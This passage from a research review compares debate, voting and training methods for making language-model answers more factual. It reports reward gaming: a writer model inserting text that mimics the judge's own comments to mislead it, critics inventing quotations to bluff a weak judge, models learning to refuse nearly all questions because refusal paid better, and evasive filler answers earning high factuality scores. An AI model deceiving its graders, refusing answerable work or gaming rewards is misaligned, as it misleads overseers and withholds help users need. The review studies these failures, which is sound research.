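Debate used up to 25 calls per answer, compared with one for the single judge. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the gain reflects both the debate and the extra calls, but they did not test a vote among separate judges. The single judge accepted 18% of the wrong answers and 52% of the right ones. By a rough calculation, if five judges made independent errors at those rates and an answer needed three votes to be accepted, they would accept about 6 wrong answers and 31 or 32 right ones, for a precision of 84%. Real judges tend to make the same mistakes on the same answers, so a real vote would probably do worse. Even so, voting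 might explain a large part of the gain in precision, though almost none of the gain in recall.

The theoretical objection to debate comes from Choi, Zhu and Li in *Debate or Vote*. Their model assumes that debaters influence each other without being any better at recognising right answers than wrong ones. If *Q*ₜ is the total weight that the debaters give to the right answer after round *t*, then on average it does not change:

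E[*Q*ₜ₊₁ | the debate so far] = *Q*ₜ

Suppose four debaters of this kind start three to one in favour of carbon dioxide, the right answer, and continue until they all agree. They will choose carbon dioxide three times out of four, whereas an immediate vote would choose it every time. If they start three to one in favour of oxygen, they will reach the right answer one time in four, whereas a vote never would. Debate makes the outcome less predictable without moving the group towards the right answer on average.

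Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, accept this result but argue that capable models break its central assumption. In their view, debate can beat a vote if a minority of debaters has the right answer and the others can recognise it. The gain over voting is then

right minority answers recovered + new right answers − right majority answers lost

On 300 questions from several subjects, for example, four slightly different versions of Qwen3-4B got 217 right by voting on their first answers. Debate corrected 16 questions on which a right answer had been outvoted and 2 that no model had first answered correctly. It also made 6 correct results wrong, so the final total was 229.

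To test whether the models respond to the quality of an argument, the researchers showed them correct and incorrect reasoning of equal length, after removing every statement of the answer. Correct reasoning moved the models further towards the right answer than incorrect reasoning did in all four combinations of model and dataset. This is good evidence that these models do not just copy each other.

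The comparison with voting is less decisive. With matched computing budgets, ordinary debate averaged 74.8% with Qwen3-4B and a vote among 20 answers averaged 71.6%. With OLMo-3-7B, the figures were 60.1% and 58.2%. Most of the Qwen gap comes from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without that set, the gap shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. Debate's score on the moral questions was also unstable, averaging 67.7% in five later runs. The researchers did not repeat the vote in those runs.

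Another test isolates the effect of exchanging arguments. Zhao and colleagues took a vote at every stage of the same debates, with a judge to break ties. Accuracy rose from 76.5% on the first answers to 78.5% after three rounds. The exchange therefore improved the answers, although the later rounds also used more calls.

Debate also eliminated some right answers. The share of questions on which at least one debater was right fell from 84% at the start to 79% after five rounds. By then, the debaters were unanimous on 96% of questions. On one set of mathematics problems, all four OLMo teams ended up less accurate than the vote on their first answers, although some minority answers were right.

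These tasks all had short answers, but so does checking a claim such as whether yeast gives off oxygen, so the dispute applies to a pipeline's checking stage, though not to its writing stage. A fair test of the Collaborative Writing Framework would give independent checkers the same model and search tool and as many calls as the debate uses, then have them vote on each claim. Ning and colleagues came close when they had graders vote after one round, but their full debate used more calls because it had a second round.

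### What a pipeline costs

In the Collaborative Writing Framework, debating one claim can take ten model calls, one for the leader's first verdict and three in each of three rounds. At four searches per call, that is up to 40 searches. An article with 20 claims could need 200 calls and 800 searches before any revision, though early agreement will usually reduce these numbers.

Fu and colleagues report that their checker used about 53,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 for SAFE and 90,000 for standard multi-agent debate, but they do not specify whether these totals are per claim or per article. The checker used 3.5 times as many tokens as SAFE, and its precision was 5.6 percentage points higher. The extra computation may be worthwhile for a medical leaflet that thousands of people will read, but not for a casual question to a chatbot.

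Developers can save money by debating only the claims that a cheaper check marks as uncertain. This works only if the check marks the claims it is likely to misjudge, since any mistake it makes with high confidence will never reach the debate. Developers can also save money by training a single model on debate transcripts, which the next section covers.

### Does revision damage flow and organisation?

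Correcting claims one at a time can leave surrounding text that no longer fits. In the Collaborative Writing Framework, the rewriting model receives one paragraph and a suggested correction, but not the neighbouring paragraphs. For example, the paragraph after the oxygen claim might begin, "So the next time you take a deep breath, think of a loaf of bread." This opening makes no sense after the correction changes oxygen to carbon dioxide, but the claim checker is unlikely to flag it because it states no fact. Removing a claim can cause similar problems, such as leaving a "therefore" that no longer follows from anything.

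The rewriting instructions limit the damage by requiring the model to preserve the style, add no facts beyond those in the original or the suggestion, and normally keep the paragraph within 1.2 times its original length. The revision stage doesn't move paragraphs, so it preserves the outline but cannot repair a badly organised draft such as the jumbled bread answer.

The available measurements come from 90 readers, 30 in each age group. Each reader scored articles from six systems on a 40-item questionnaire. A model grader also scored the articles on the same criteria. Both used a scale from 0 to 5.

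| Audience | Readers: before revision | Readers: after | Model grader: before | Model grader: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 3.542 | 3.480 | 3.683 | 3.330 |
| Teenagers | 3.845 | 3.783 | 3.066 | 3.020 |
| Adults | 3.994 | 3.944 | 3.603 | 3.457 |

Every score fell after revision, though the readers' scores fell by only 0.05 to 0.06 points. Fu and colleagues suggest that corrections add formal qualifications and more information to the text, which makes it harder to read, especially for children. The model grader's scores fell most for children, but children's own ratings fell no more than teenagers'.

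These totals show very little about organisation. Only three of the 40 items directly cover organisation or flow: whether the paragraph order is easy to follow, the wording reads smoothly, and the structure helps the reader follow the author's thinking. If all the rubric's dimensions had equal weight, these items would make up less than 8% of the total score. A fall of 0.06 could then mean that all three dropped by 0.8 points while everything else stayed the same, or that organisation did not change. The readers' answers to those three items could show which happened, but the published results do not break them down by system.

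## Can the benefits of debate be trained into one model?

Training can give a single model much of the benefit of debate, at least on short questions with one right answer. On one set of maths problems, trained models outscored the three-model debates they had learned from. There is less evidence on long answers. Training a writer against a critic that looked for false claims made biographies more accurate, and in one test this training needed about a sixth as many fact checks as an exhaustive method. Only one of the studies below scored organisation separately, and its texts were debate speeches.

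The main advantage of a trained model is that it answers in a single call, without a debate-and-verification pipeline or later corrections that can damage the surrounding text.

### Three ways to learn from a debate

Suppose three copies of a model debate which gas yeast gives off. Two end up with carbon dioxide and one with oxygen. Developers can use SFT to train the model on only the two final answers that agree, or use DPO to train it on pairs in which the oxygen answer is the worse one.

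The other approach is to train two opposing roles. A writer earns a reward when its answer survives criticism, and a critic earns one for finding an error. This still requires a judge, such as a fact-checker or a model grader, to decide whether the critic is right.

Long answers have no majority version to use as a label, for the same reason that voting does not work for essays. Developers could instead have models debate one claim at a time, but the majority-label studies described below all used questions with short final answers.

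### Majority answers as labels

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods of training on the same debates without using the true answers. Three copies of a small model debated each maths question for two rounds. SFT used only the answers that matched the final majority answer, while DPO and KTO also used the dissenting ones. GRPO gave each fresh answer a reward of 1 if it matched the majority answer and 0 if it did not.

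*Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on GSM-Plus, a set of maths word problems altered to induce errors in models. The table shows the models' accuracy when answering alone, in per cent. The first row averages four models on three maths tests, and the second averages three models on GSM-Plus.

| Study | Before | SFT | KTO | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
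| Samanta and colleagues | 32.7 | 31.8 | 44.2 | 46.6 | 38.6 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 57.5 | 57.8 | – | 61.8 | 66.7 |

In both studies SFT produced almost no improvement on average, but DPO did best in one and GRPO in the other. One possible reason is that Srivastava and colleagues' GRPO training also rewarded brevity and correct formatting, whereas Samanta and colleagues' rewarded only matching the majority. The model matters too, since GRPO came first for Phi 4B, one of the four models in the first row.

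Srivastava and colleagues also compared trained models with the debates themselves. Across six models, average accuracy on GSM-Plus was 57.6% for a single model before training, 64.1% for a three-way debate and 66.5% for a single model after GRPO. On these problems, training therefore improved accuracy slightly more than debate did. But on GSM8K, an easier set of problems, Qwen 7B's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 88.3% after training. A second round of debate and training added little, and it lowered the smallest model's accuracy on GSM-Plus by 2.8 points.

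The quality of the debate limits the quality of the labels. In Srivastava and colleagues' early tests, small models often switched from a correct answer to a wrong one that another copy had stated confidently. On GSM-Plus, the rate was 28%. Telling the models to criticise specific steps, and to add a new step of reasoning before changing an answer, reduced it to 13%.

Debate may also produce better labels than a simple vote. When Samanta and colleagues used DPO to train on labels from a vote on the copies' first answers, accuracy rose by an average of 5.7 points across four models and two tests. With labels from the full debate, it rose by 13.3 points. But the debate produced twice as many answers per question, and the training prompts included the other copies' arguments, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

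Training on labels from debate worked nearly as well as training on true answers. Samanta and colleagues trained Llama 8B with GRPO on each kind of label, then tested it in debates. On the MATH benchmark, it scored 44.8% with debate labels and 48.6% with true answers. On GSM8K, it scored 84.2% with debate labels and 83.2% with true answers.

This is surprising because, before training, the majority answer in Llama 8B's debates was right on only 32.8% of MATH questions, so many of the labels were probably wrong. The researchers limited answers to 256 tokens, and one explanation is that training partly taught the models to finish within that limit. An untrained Qwen 2B scored 3.8% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 20%, so most of its answers must have been incomplete or unreadable. Samanta and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to better reasoning,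 and report that it persisted without the token limit.

All these tests scored short final answers. Learning to give a complete solution within 256 tokens may not make a model's long answers more accurate, and Srivastava and colleagues say their method still needs testing on open-ended text.

### Debates with stronger teachers

SFT does much better when the debate includes stronger models. In *Debate, Reflect, and Distill*, Zhou, Huang and Liao (2025) had a small student model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, debate GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro for up to four rounds. After each round, a program compared every answer with the answer key. Models with wrong answers then had to reflect on their mistakes and received feedback from the models with right answers.

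In the SFT stage, the student learned from the correct answers. In the DPO stage, each prompt contained the question and the previous round of debate, including the reflections and feedback. The preferred response reached the right answer, and the rejected response did not. Unlike labelling by majority vote, this method cannot reward a mistake that the debaters share, but it requires an answer key.

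The student's average score on science multiple-choice questions and competition maths rose from 24.0% to 36.0% after SFT and to 38.2% after DPO. Most of the gain from SFT came from having strong teachers rather than from debate, since SFT on Claude 3.5's answers alone gave 35.2%. DPO helped most in physics (29.2% to 34.8%) and slightly lowered the maths score.

The criticism itself was useful, however. When Zhou and colleagues asked the trained student to review its physics answers, accuracy rose from 34.8% to 36.9%. A student trained without the reflections and feedback reached only 31.4% after the same review. Finding its own mistakes would also help a model write long answers, but these tests measured only whether the final answer was right.

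### SFT, DPO and web search on argumentative text

*InspireDebate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is closer to long-form writing, because its models argue for or against a proposition over several rounds. It first trained a model with SFT on arguments about 100 topics, which GPT-4o had written with the reasoning set out. The trained model then debated 510 more topics, and an automatic scorer chose the better and worse speeches for DPO.

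The scorer rates six qualities from 0 to 1. Four concern presentation: emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement and relevance. The other two are the share of factual claims that a web search supports and the share of conclusions that follow logically. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 new topics, first without and then with web search during the debate.

| Training | Presentation | Facts and logic | Overall |
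|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.366 → 0.381 | 0.448 → 0.573 | 0.393 → 0.445 |
| DPO only | 0.483 → 0.553 | 0.505 → 0.626 | 0.490 → 0.577 |
| SFT only | 0.625 → 0.652 | 0.544 → 0.643 | 0.598 → 0.649 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.723 → 0.746 | 0.589 → 0.704 | 0.678 → 0.732 |

SFT helped more than DPO here, the reverse of the maths results, probably because the examples came from a different source. In the maths studies, SFT trained the models on their own answers, while here, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, it trained them on a stronger model's output. Part of SFT's gain may also come from fewer refusals, since untrained open models sometimes refused to argue a side and SFT was meant to stop this.

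Web search mainly improved the score for facts and logic, which rose by 0.10 to 0.13 in every row. An untrained model with search scored higher (0.573) than a model without search that had only SFT (0.544) or only DPO (0.505). Combining search with both SFT and DPO raised the score to 0.704.

The same scorer was used to choose the DPO pairs and measure the results, which may have inflated DPO's scores. The scorer's factual scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with human judgements. But people also rated the debates, including their arrangement, which is whether the order and structure of an argument help to present it. The human scores for arrangement rose from 0.43 to 0.69 for Llama, and by between 0.22 and 0.44 for the other three models.

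This is some of the most direct human evidence that training can improve organisation. However, the comparison is between untrained models and the complete system, including web search, so it does not show whether SFT or DPO caused the improvement. A good debating speech is also organised to persuade, and training that rewards emotional appeal could make an explanation of a medical treatment worse.

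### A critic that chooses what to check

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trained a writer and a critic against each other. Their method, reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, works as follows:

1. The writer produces ten biographies of the same person.
2. The critic reads each one and names a claim that is likely to be false.
3. FActScore checks that claim against Wikipedia.
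4. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0. If it is true, the writer earns 1 and the critic 0.
5. DPO trains the writer to prefer biographies that passed over those that failed. It also trains the critic to prefer claims that turned out to be false.

The idea rests on a simple identity. Let *R*(*c*) be 1 if claim *c* is true and 0 if it is false. An answer with *n* claims has no errors when

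min(*R*(*c*₁), …, *R*(*c*ₙ)) = 1

A perfect critic would find this minimum by going straight to a false claim, without testing every claim as an exhaustive checker does. Suppose a biography has 25 claims, two of them false. Checking one claim at random would reward the writer 92% of the time, but a perfect critic would always pick a false claim, so the writer would never be rewarded. As the critic improves, the reward therefore gets closer to the all-or-nothing reward of Binary RAR, described in the section on live fact-checkers.

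The researchers compared this with FactTune, which checks every claim, and with ArmoRM, a general reward model that does not check claims. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on eight-sentence biographies of 50 people.

| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision (%) | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3 | – |
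| FactTune | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7 | 439,000 |
| Adversarial critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9 | 77,000 |

The writer's lead in precision over FactTune is small for a test of 50 people, and the writer also made slightly fewer correct claims. The reduction in checks is much clearer. It grew with length, from a factor of 4.4 for four-sentence biographies to 5.7 for eight-sentence ones, so it might be larger for answers with 100 claims. These counts do not include the compute used to train and run the critic.

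Two further tests, on the smaller Qwen3-4B, show that the method depends on informative verdicts and on training the critic. When random verdicts replaced FActScore's, precision fell slightly below that of the untrained model. With a frozen critic, precision was about the same as with a trained one (82.5% against 81.7%), but the writer made fewer correct claims (17.8 against 21.6) because it had learned to pass a fixed critic by making fewer claims overall.

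The method also worked on code, where the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. After training with this method, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 56.6% across several programming benchmarks, compared with 55.1% before training and 55.9% after training on a fixed set of tests. The method ran about 192,000 tests, while training on the fixed set ran 7.9 million.

The biography test applies to long-form answers better than the other experiments in this section, because it scores many claims per text against evidence. But the prompt fixed the number of sentences, which removed much of the incentive to write less. FActScore was both the training reward and the final score, and the main tests did not measure fluency or organisation.

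### A critic that argues before a judge

Many questions can't be settled by a Wikipedia page, so Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had a model grader, which debate researchers call the judge, decide whether the critic was right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model grader supplies the reward.) The same model criticised each solution under a different prompt. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then read the problem, the solution and the critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the writer, the writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

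Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% when the judge worked without a critic and at 74.7% with one. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it later declined while the judge's scores kept rising, a sign of reward hacking. This stability would be valuable for long answers, because developers often have no true answers they can use to decide when to stop training.

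The transcripts show that, without a critic, the writer learned to mislead the judge by inserting comments that looked like the judge's own. It did so in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the writer did not develop this trick, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

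The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long text. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, the critic quibbled over the wording of problems, despite instructions to confirm correct solutions. A 150-word limit would constrain a critic of a long answer more tightly, because it might have 100 claims to examine.

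When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, a single critique protected it less well. Letting the writer reply to the critique raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached with one critique. But the critic facing this weak judge often bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely accusing the writer of misreading the problem.

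Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, say they tolerate some dishonesty from the critic because developers keep only the writer's first answer once training is over. A dishonest critic therefore does no harm if its attacks improve that answer. The finished model also takes no more compute to run than one trained without a critic. Training takes more compute, because half of each batch trains the critic and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

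The earlier paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) aimed to help the judge reach the right verdict. The DeepMind results are more relevant here because they measure the writer's answers. But they cover only the final answers to maths problems, and a solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning. Readers of a long answer want the explanation. Kenton and colleagues also warn that on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

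### When a critique helps a weak judge

Other experiments from 2026 suggest that the benefit depends on the models. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent study of debate games on an easier maths benchmark. The writer became more accurate even though the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, so it seems a writer can improve while the judge becomes less reliable.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, using a frozen critic was no better than using no critic, which is consistent with the biography results. But they also cite a forum experiment that imitated training by choosing the best of many samples. In that experiment, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic improved it only a little more.

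Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested critiques without any training. A strong model answered programming-contest problems or grid puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. The judge saw either the strong model's defence of its answer or a debate between that model and a critic. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 14 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no clear difference for the other two pairs.

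Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In one case, a program had to build a tree with a required total, but its check missed some impossible totals. The judge accepted the program until the critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes has a total of at least 5, so a total of 3 is impossible. The judge could verify this in a few steps.

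The judge in one of the pairs that did not benefit was gpt-oss-20B. It had checked the answer in 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the answer, but in 16% when it also saw a critique. In one example, the critic correctly said that a program failed on an input of 0, and the judge rejected the objection by citing a line of code that did not exist.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. For the three successful pairs, when the judge saw only the answer and that message, it gave the same verdict as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues caution that later rounds might still matter during training.

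Their successful critiques made a point that the judge could check from the material in front of it. The judge would need outside evidence to check many factual objections to a long answer. Objections to organisation are easier to check, because the judge only has to reread the answer. For example, a critic could point out that the jumbled bread answer describes the oven before the dough has risen. None of these experiments trained a critic to make such objections, and a critic rewarded for winning might learn to find fault with any order.

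## Do the gains survive when all methods are tested alike?

Most of the gains described so far were measured by researchers testing their own methods, each with a different base model, set of questions and checker. Two teams have since each compared several methods under the same conditions. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO and KTO did best on unfamiliar prompts, but its factuality score compares whole answers instead of checking claims. Amatya and colleagues (2026) trained models with five methods that aim to improve accuracy and found almost no improvement over the base model. Their training runs were small, so the result is better evidence that these methods don't easily produce large gains than that they don't work.

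### General preference training on one older model

Janiak and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, and trained it with SFT on general instructions. They then trained four models from that SFT model, using DPO, KTO, PPO (an older algorithm for online reinforcement learning) and ORPO. ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss and needs no reference model. The training data covered general and safety preferences, and none of it was selected by fact-checking.

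Llama 3.1 70B graded each answer by comparing it with a reference answer on several criteria. The scores below are the percentage of answers it judged at least as good as the reference. AlpacaEval's prompts differ from the training prompts in subject, while the sequential instructions are harder versions of familiar ones.

| Training | Factuality: familiar prompts | Factuality: AlpacaEval | Factuality: sequential instructions | Conciseness: AlpacaEval |
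|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.0 | 60.5 | 75.8 | 48.7 |
| PPO | 77.6 | 58.9 | 75.4 | 56.1 |
| ORPO | 77.6 | 62.1 | 81.1 | 44.1 |
| DPO | 76.5 | 66.2 | 85.0 | 25.6 |
| KTO | 79.7 | 66.9 | 85.8 | 31.9 |

On familiar prompts the methods were close. On the other two sets, DPO and KTO led SFT by 6 to 10 points.

The factuality score covers completeness as well as accuracy, and the grader had no evidence beyond the reference. In one published example, the reference says that painting a room takes about 8 hours. The SFT model answered 8 to 12 hours, depending on the detail required and the painter's skill, and the grader marked this as more factual. Extra detail can evidently raise the score, and DPO and KTO also produced the least concise answers. A separate classifier checked summaries for claims that the source text did not support. With low sampling randomness, all five models scored between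 82.8% and 83.2%, so DPO and KTO lost their advantage on the one test that compared statements with a source.

Human annotators agreed with the grader on 77.6% of factuality verdicts but only 63.2% of conciseness verdicts. There were two possible verdicts (at least as good as the reference, or worse), so random guessing would agree about half the time. They judged answers from four models that are not in the table, one of which was the grader itself.

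Other details also weaken the ranking. The SFT model had no safety data, so its training data differed from the other models' as well as its training method. For PPO with low randomness, one table gives a factuality score of 58.9% on AlpacaEval, while another implies 65.7%, which would put PPO level with KTO. The pattern also did not recur on a second model, Qwen2. There, SFT's factuality score was 13 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar prompts and 32 points higher on the sequential instructions, a better change than any preference method showed. The paper does not give the Qwen2 scores, so SFT may have scored low on the familiar prompts.

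### Repeating five factuality experiments

Amatya and colleagues chose five methods designed specifically for accuracy. Earlier sections covered three of them: FLAME, which uses DPO; FactAlign, which uses KTO; and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' GRPO training against a live fact-checker, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, were developed on short questions.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trains reasoning models with GRPO. The reward combines a score for the final answer, the share of facts in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports, and a term for correct formatting.

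In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the prompt to tell a model how much it knew about each question. They asked the model each question six times, sorted the questions into four groups according to whether any answer was right and whether the answers agreed, and added a description of the group to the prompt. They trained the model on these prompts with SFT and PPO, and used a second model to correct its answers from retrieved passages. On three sets of short questions, Llama-3 8B correctly answered 61.5% of the questions it knew after ordinary SFT and 64.3% after DPO. With the descriptions, it answered 72.3% after SFT, 73.8% after PPO and 74.3% once retrieval was added. Most of the gain over ordinary SFT therefore came from adding the descriptions to the prompt.

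Amatya and colleagues first repeated each experiment as closely as they could in its original set-up. For FactAlign and KnowRL, they also tested the models the original researchers had released. The table shows gains in percentage points.

| Method and model | Measure | Published gain | Repeated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, Llama-2 70B | FActScore on biographies, against ordinary SFT and DPO | 5.6 | 2.6 |
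| FactAlign, released Llama-3 8B | F1@100 on LongFact | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| FactGRPO, Llama-3.1 8B | VeriScore precision on biographies | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| FAITH, Llama-3 8B | Precision on known questions, from PPO alone | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| KnowRL, released 7B model | Accuracy on the questions it attempted | 2.6 | 3.7 |

When Amatya and colleagues repeated FLAME's experiments, their results matched the paper more closely on the harm from ordinary preference training than on the proposed fix. Training on helpfulness pairs lowered precision on biographies by 2.3 points, compared with the published 2.4. But FLAME's win rate against the model with ordinary SFT and DPO was 37.7%, compared with the published 51.2%. FLAME's reward models were never released, so Amatya and colleagues used others, and they also used a newer grader.

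FactAlign's released model gives the best evidence that one of these methods works. It and its base model answered the same 190 questions, and the checker scored their answers in one session. Unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer, supported ones rose from 30.5 to 32.4, and precision rose from 67.5% to 73.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in F1@100 runs from 1.3 to 4.2 points. The gain was similar, at 3.1 points, when an index of Wikipedia replaced web search.

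However, when Amatya and colleagues trained a small Gemma model with FactAlign themselves, without the general preference data, F1@100 fell by 2.6 points. Huang and Chen's own test without that data had also shown no gain.

### When refusing pays better than answering

KnowRL's gain in the table comes from answering fewer questions. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers, the released model declined 93.0% and got 2 of the remaining 35 right. Its base model declined 10.2% and got 9 of the remaining 449 right. Accuracy on attempted questions therefore rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, although the number of right answers fell.

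The reward explains why a model might learn to do this. A right answer earns 2, a refusal earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, attempting the question earns on average

2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1

Refusing always scores 1, which is better than answering scores on average whenever *p* is below two-thirds. A model that would be right 60% of the time averages 0.8 by answering and 1 by refusing. The general cut-off in the section on live fact-checkers gives the same result. Compared with refusing, a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 2, so the cut-off is 2/(1 + 2), or two-thirds.

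In the version Amatya and colleagues describe, wrong attempts can also earn up to 1 point for supported facts in the reasoning. This has little effect on the cut-off, which would still be 60% if wrong attempts earned an average of 0.5 points.

In four of the five training runs, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions, and its output shrank from 344 tokens to 89. A bug had cut the number of facts reaching the factuality term by more than half, but fixing it did not prevent the collapse. The fifth run began with SFT and used the paper's gentler settings, and its refusal rate stayed at about 0.2%. The model did not learn in any of the runs to refuse only the questions it was likely to get wrong.

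Ren and colleagues' own results show a milder form of the same trade. They tested models on 300 SimpleQA questions, and the published percentages correspond to these numbers for the 7B DeepSeek model:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| Self-Refine | 6 | 232 | 62 |
| SFT | 23 | 250 | 27 |
| DPO | 12 | 264 | 24 |
| KnowRL | 5 | 173 | 122 |

KnowRL turned 61 wrong answers into refusals, which is useful if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. It did not help the model answer more questions correctly. SFT produced the most correct answers, but also more wrong ones than the untrained model.

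Penalising refusals brings back guessing. When Ren and colleagues changed the reward for a refusal from 1 to −1, the same as for a wrong answer, attempting a question could never score worse than refusing. The model's refusal rate rose early in training and then fell, and it ended with 78.7% of answers wrong, compared with 78.0% before training.

### The same five methods on one 8B model

For the common test, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method, using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added while the model's own weights stay fixed. VeriScore checked the long answers, and a language model labelled whether each claim was relevant to the question. In the relevance-filtered columns, irrelevant claims do not count as correct but still count toward the total. All figures are percentages except the numbers of claims.

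| Method | Biographies: claims | Precision | Filtered precision | Filtered F1@20 | AlpacaFact: claims | Precision | Filtered precision | Filtered F1@19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 | 29.4 | 61.8 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 | 26.6 | 62.1 | 50.0 | 49.2 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 | 28.1 | 59.8 | 48.4 | 47.8 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 | 33.1 | 58.2 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
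| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 | 25.4 | 62.4 | 47.1 | 48.9 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 9.7 | 1.2 |

Only two of the gains are statistically significant, and both are on biographies. FAITH raised filtered precision from 28.3% to 37.2%, but its biographies were about three words long and contained an average of 0.4 supported claims. Its F1@20 was only 3.6% because recall was close to zero.

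The other significant gain, FactGRPO's 1.7 points in filtered F1@20, depends on the choice of *K*. Amatya and colleagues had set *K* at the median number of claims across the models they were comparing. Including the final version of FactGRPO in that group raised the median from 20 to 23, and with *K* at 23 the gain is no longer significant. KnowRL made biographies significantly less accurate on every measure in the table.

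### Little change after the supervised stage

Four of the methods begin with SFT and then add preference training or reinforcement learning. Amatya and colleagues also scored the models after SFT alone. The table gives VeriScore precision, in per cent, after SFT and after the full method.

| Method | Biographies | AlpacaFact |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 33.4 → 33.8 | 59.4 → 62.1 |
| KnowRL | 27.0 → 28.1 | 58.4 → 58.2 |
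| FactGRPO | 35.3 → 34.2 | 61.6 → 62.4 |
| FAITH | 37.3 → 37.4 | 10.3 → 10.1 |

None of the differences is significant, and neither are those in F1@K. Training on fresh answers worked no better than training on answers prepared beforehand. Amatya and colleagues suggest that SFT fixes the format and length of the answers, which leaves the later stage little room to change what the metrics count.

Results on short questions support the part about format. On TruthfulQA, the 8B model was right 41.6% of the time before training, 23.1% after FactGRPO and 17.0% after FAITH. Nearly all of the drop came from SFT rather than reinforcement learning, since the scores were already 23.6% and 16.5% after SFT.

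But too little training would also produce small differences. Amatya and colleagues ran FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11% of the original number. The average reward rose from 0.704 to 0.718, while individual batches varied by as much as 0.9. The model had hardly begun to learn from the reward, so this run is weak evidence of what the full training would do.

In the original experiment, SFT raised precision by about 11 points on average over six question sets, but in the common test it left precision on both biographies and AlpacaFact within half a point of the base model's. Amatya and colleagues used the same base model as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and the same 3,000 SFT examples, which Chen's team had released. The shortage of reinforcement learning steps cannot explain the result for SFT, which involves no reinforcement learning. Training small adapters instead of the whole model could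 be the reason, as could differences in how the answers were scored.

### Filler and three-word biographies

Amatya and colleagues read some of FactGRPO's answers to find out what its reward encouraged. One prompt asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named three famous designers. VeriScore rated nearly all of this as true, so the answer scored 0.93 on the factuality term. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

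The relevance term adds at most 0.1, too little to correct this. A real attempt at a biography, with 10 of its 25 claims supported, would score 10/26, or 0.38, and at most 0.48 with the relevance term. The evasive answers came from a run without the relevance term, but a second run with the full reward gave almost the same results. In both runs, the reward rose with the number of filler claims.

It is less clear that training made filler more common. Filler claims appeared in about two-fifths of the biographies from every method that wrote at length. Applying the filter to the biographies lowered the base model's precision by 6.8 points, more than any trained model's. On AlpacaFact, however, FactGRPO's precision fell the most (15.3 points, against 12.7 for the base model). Filler plainly earns reward, but the model may have had too little training to exploit this fully.

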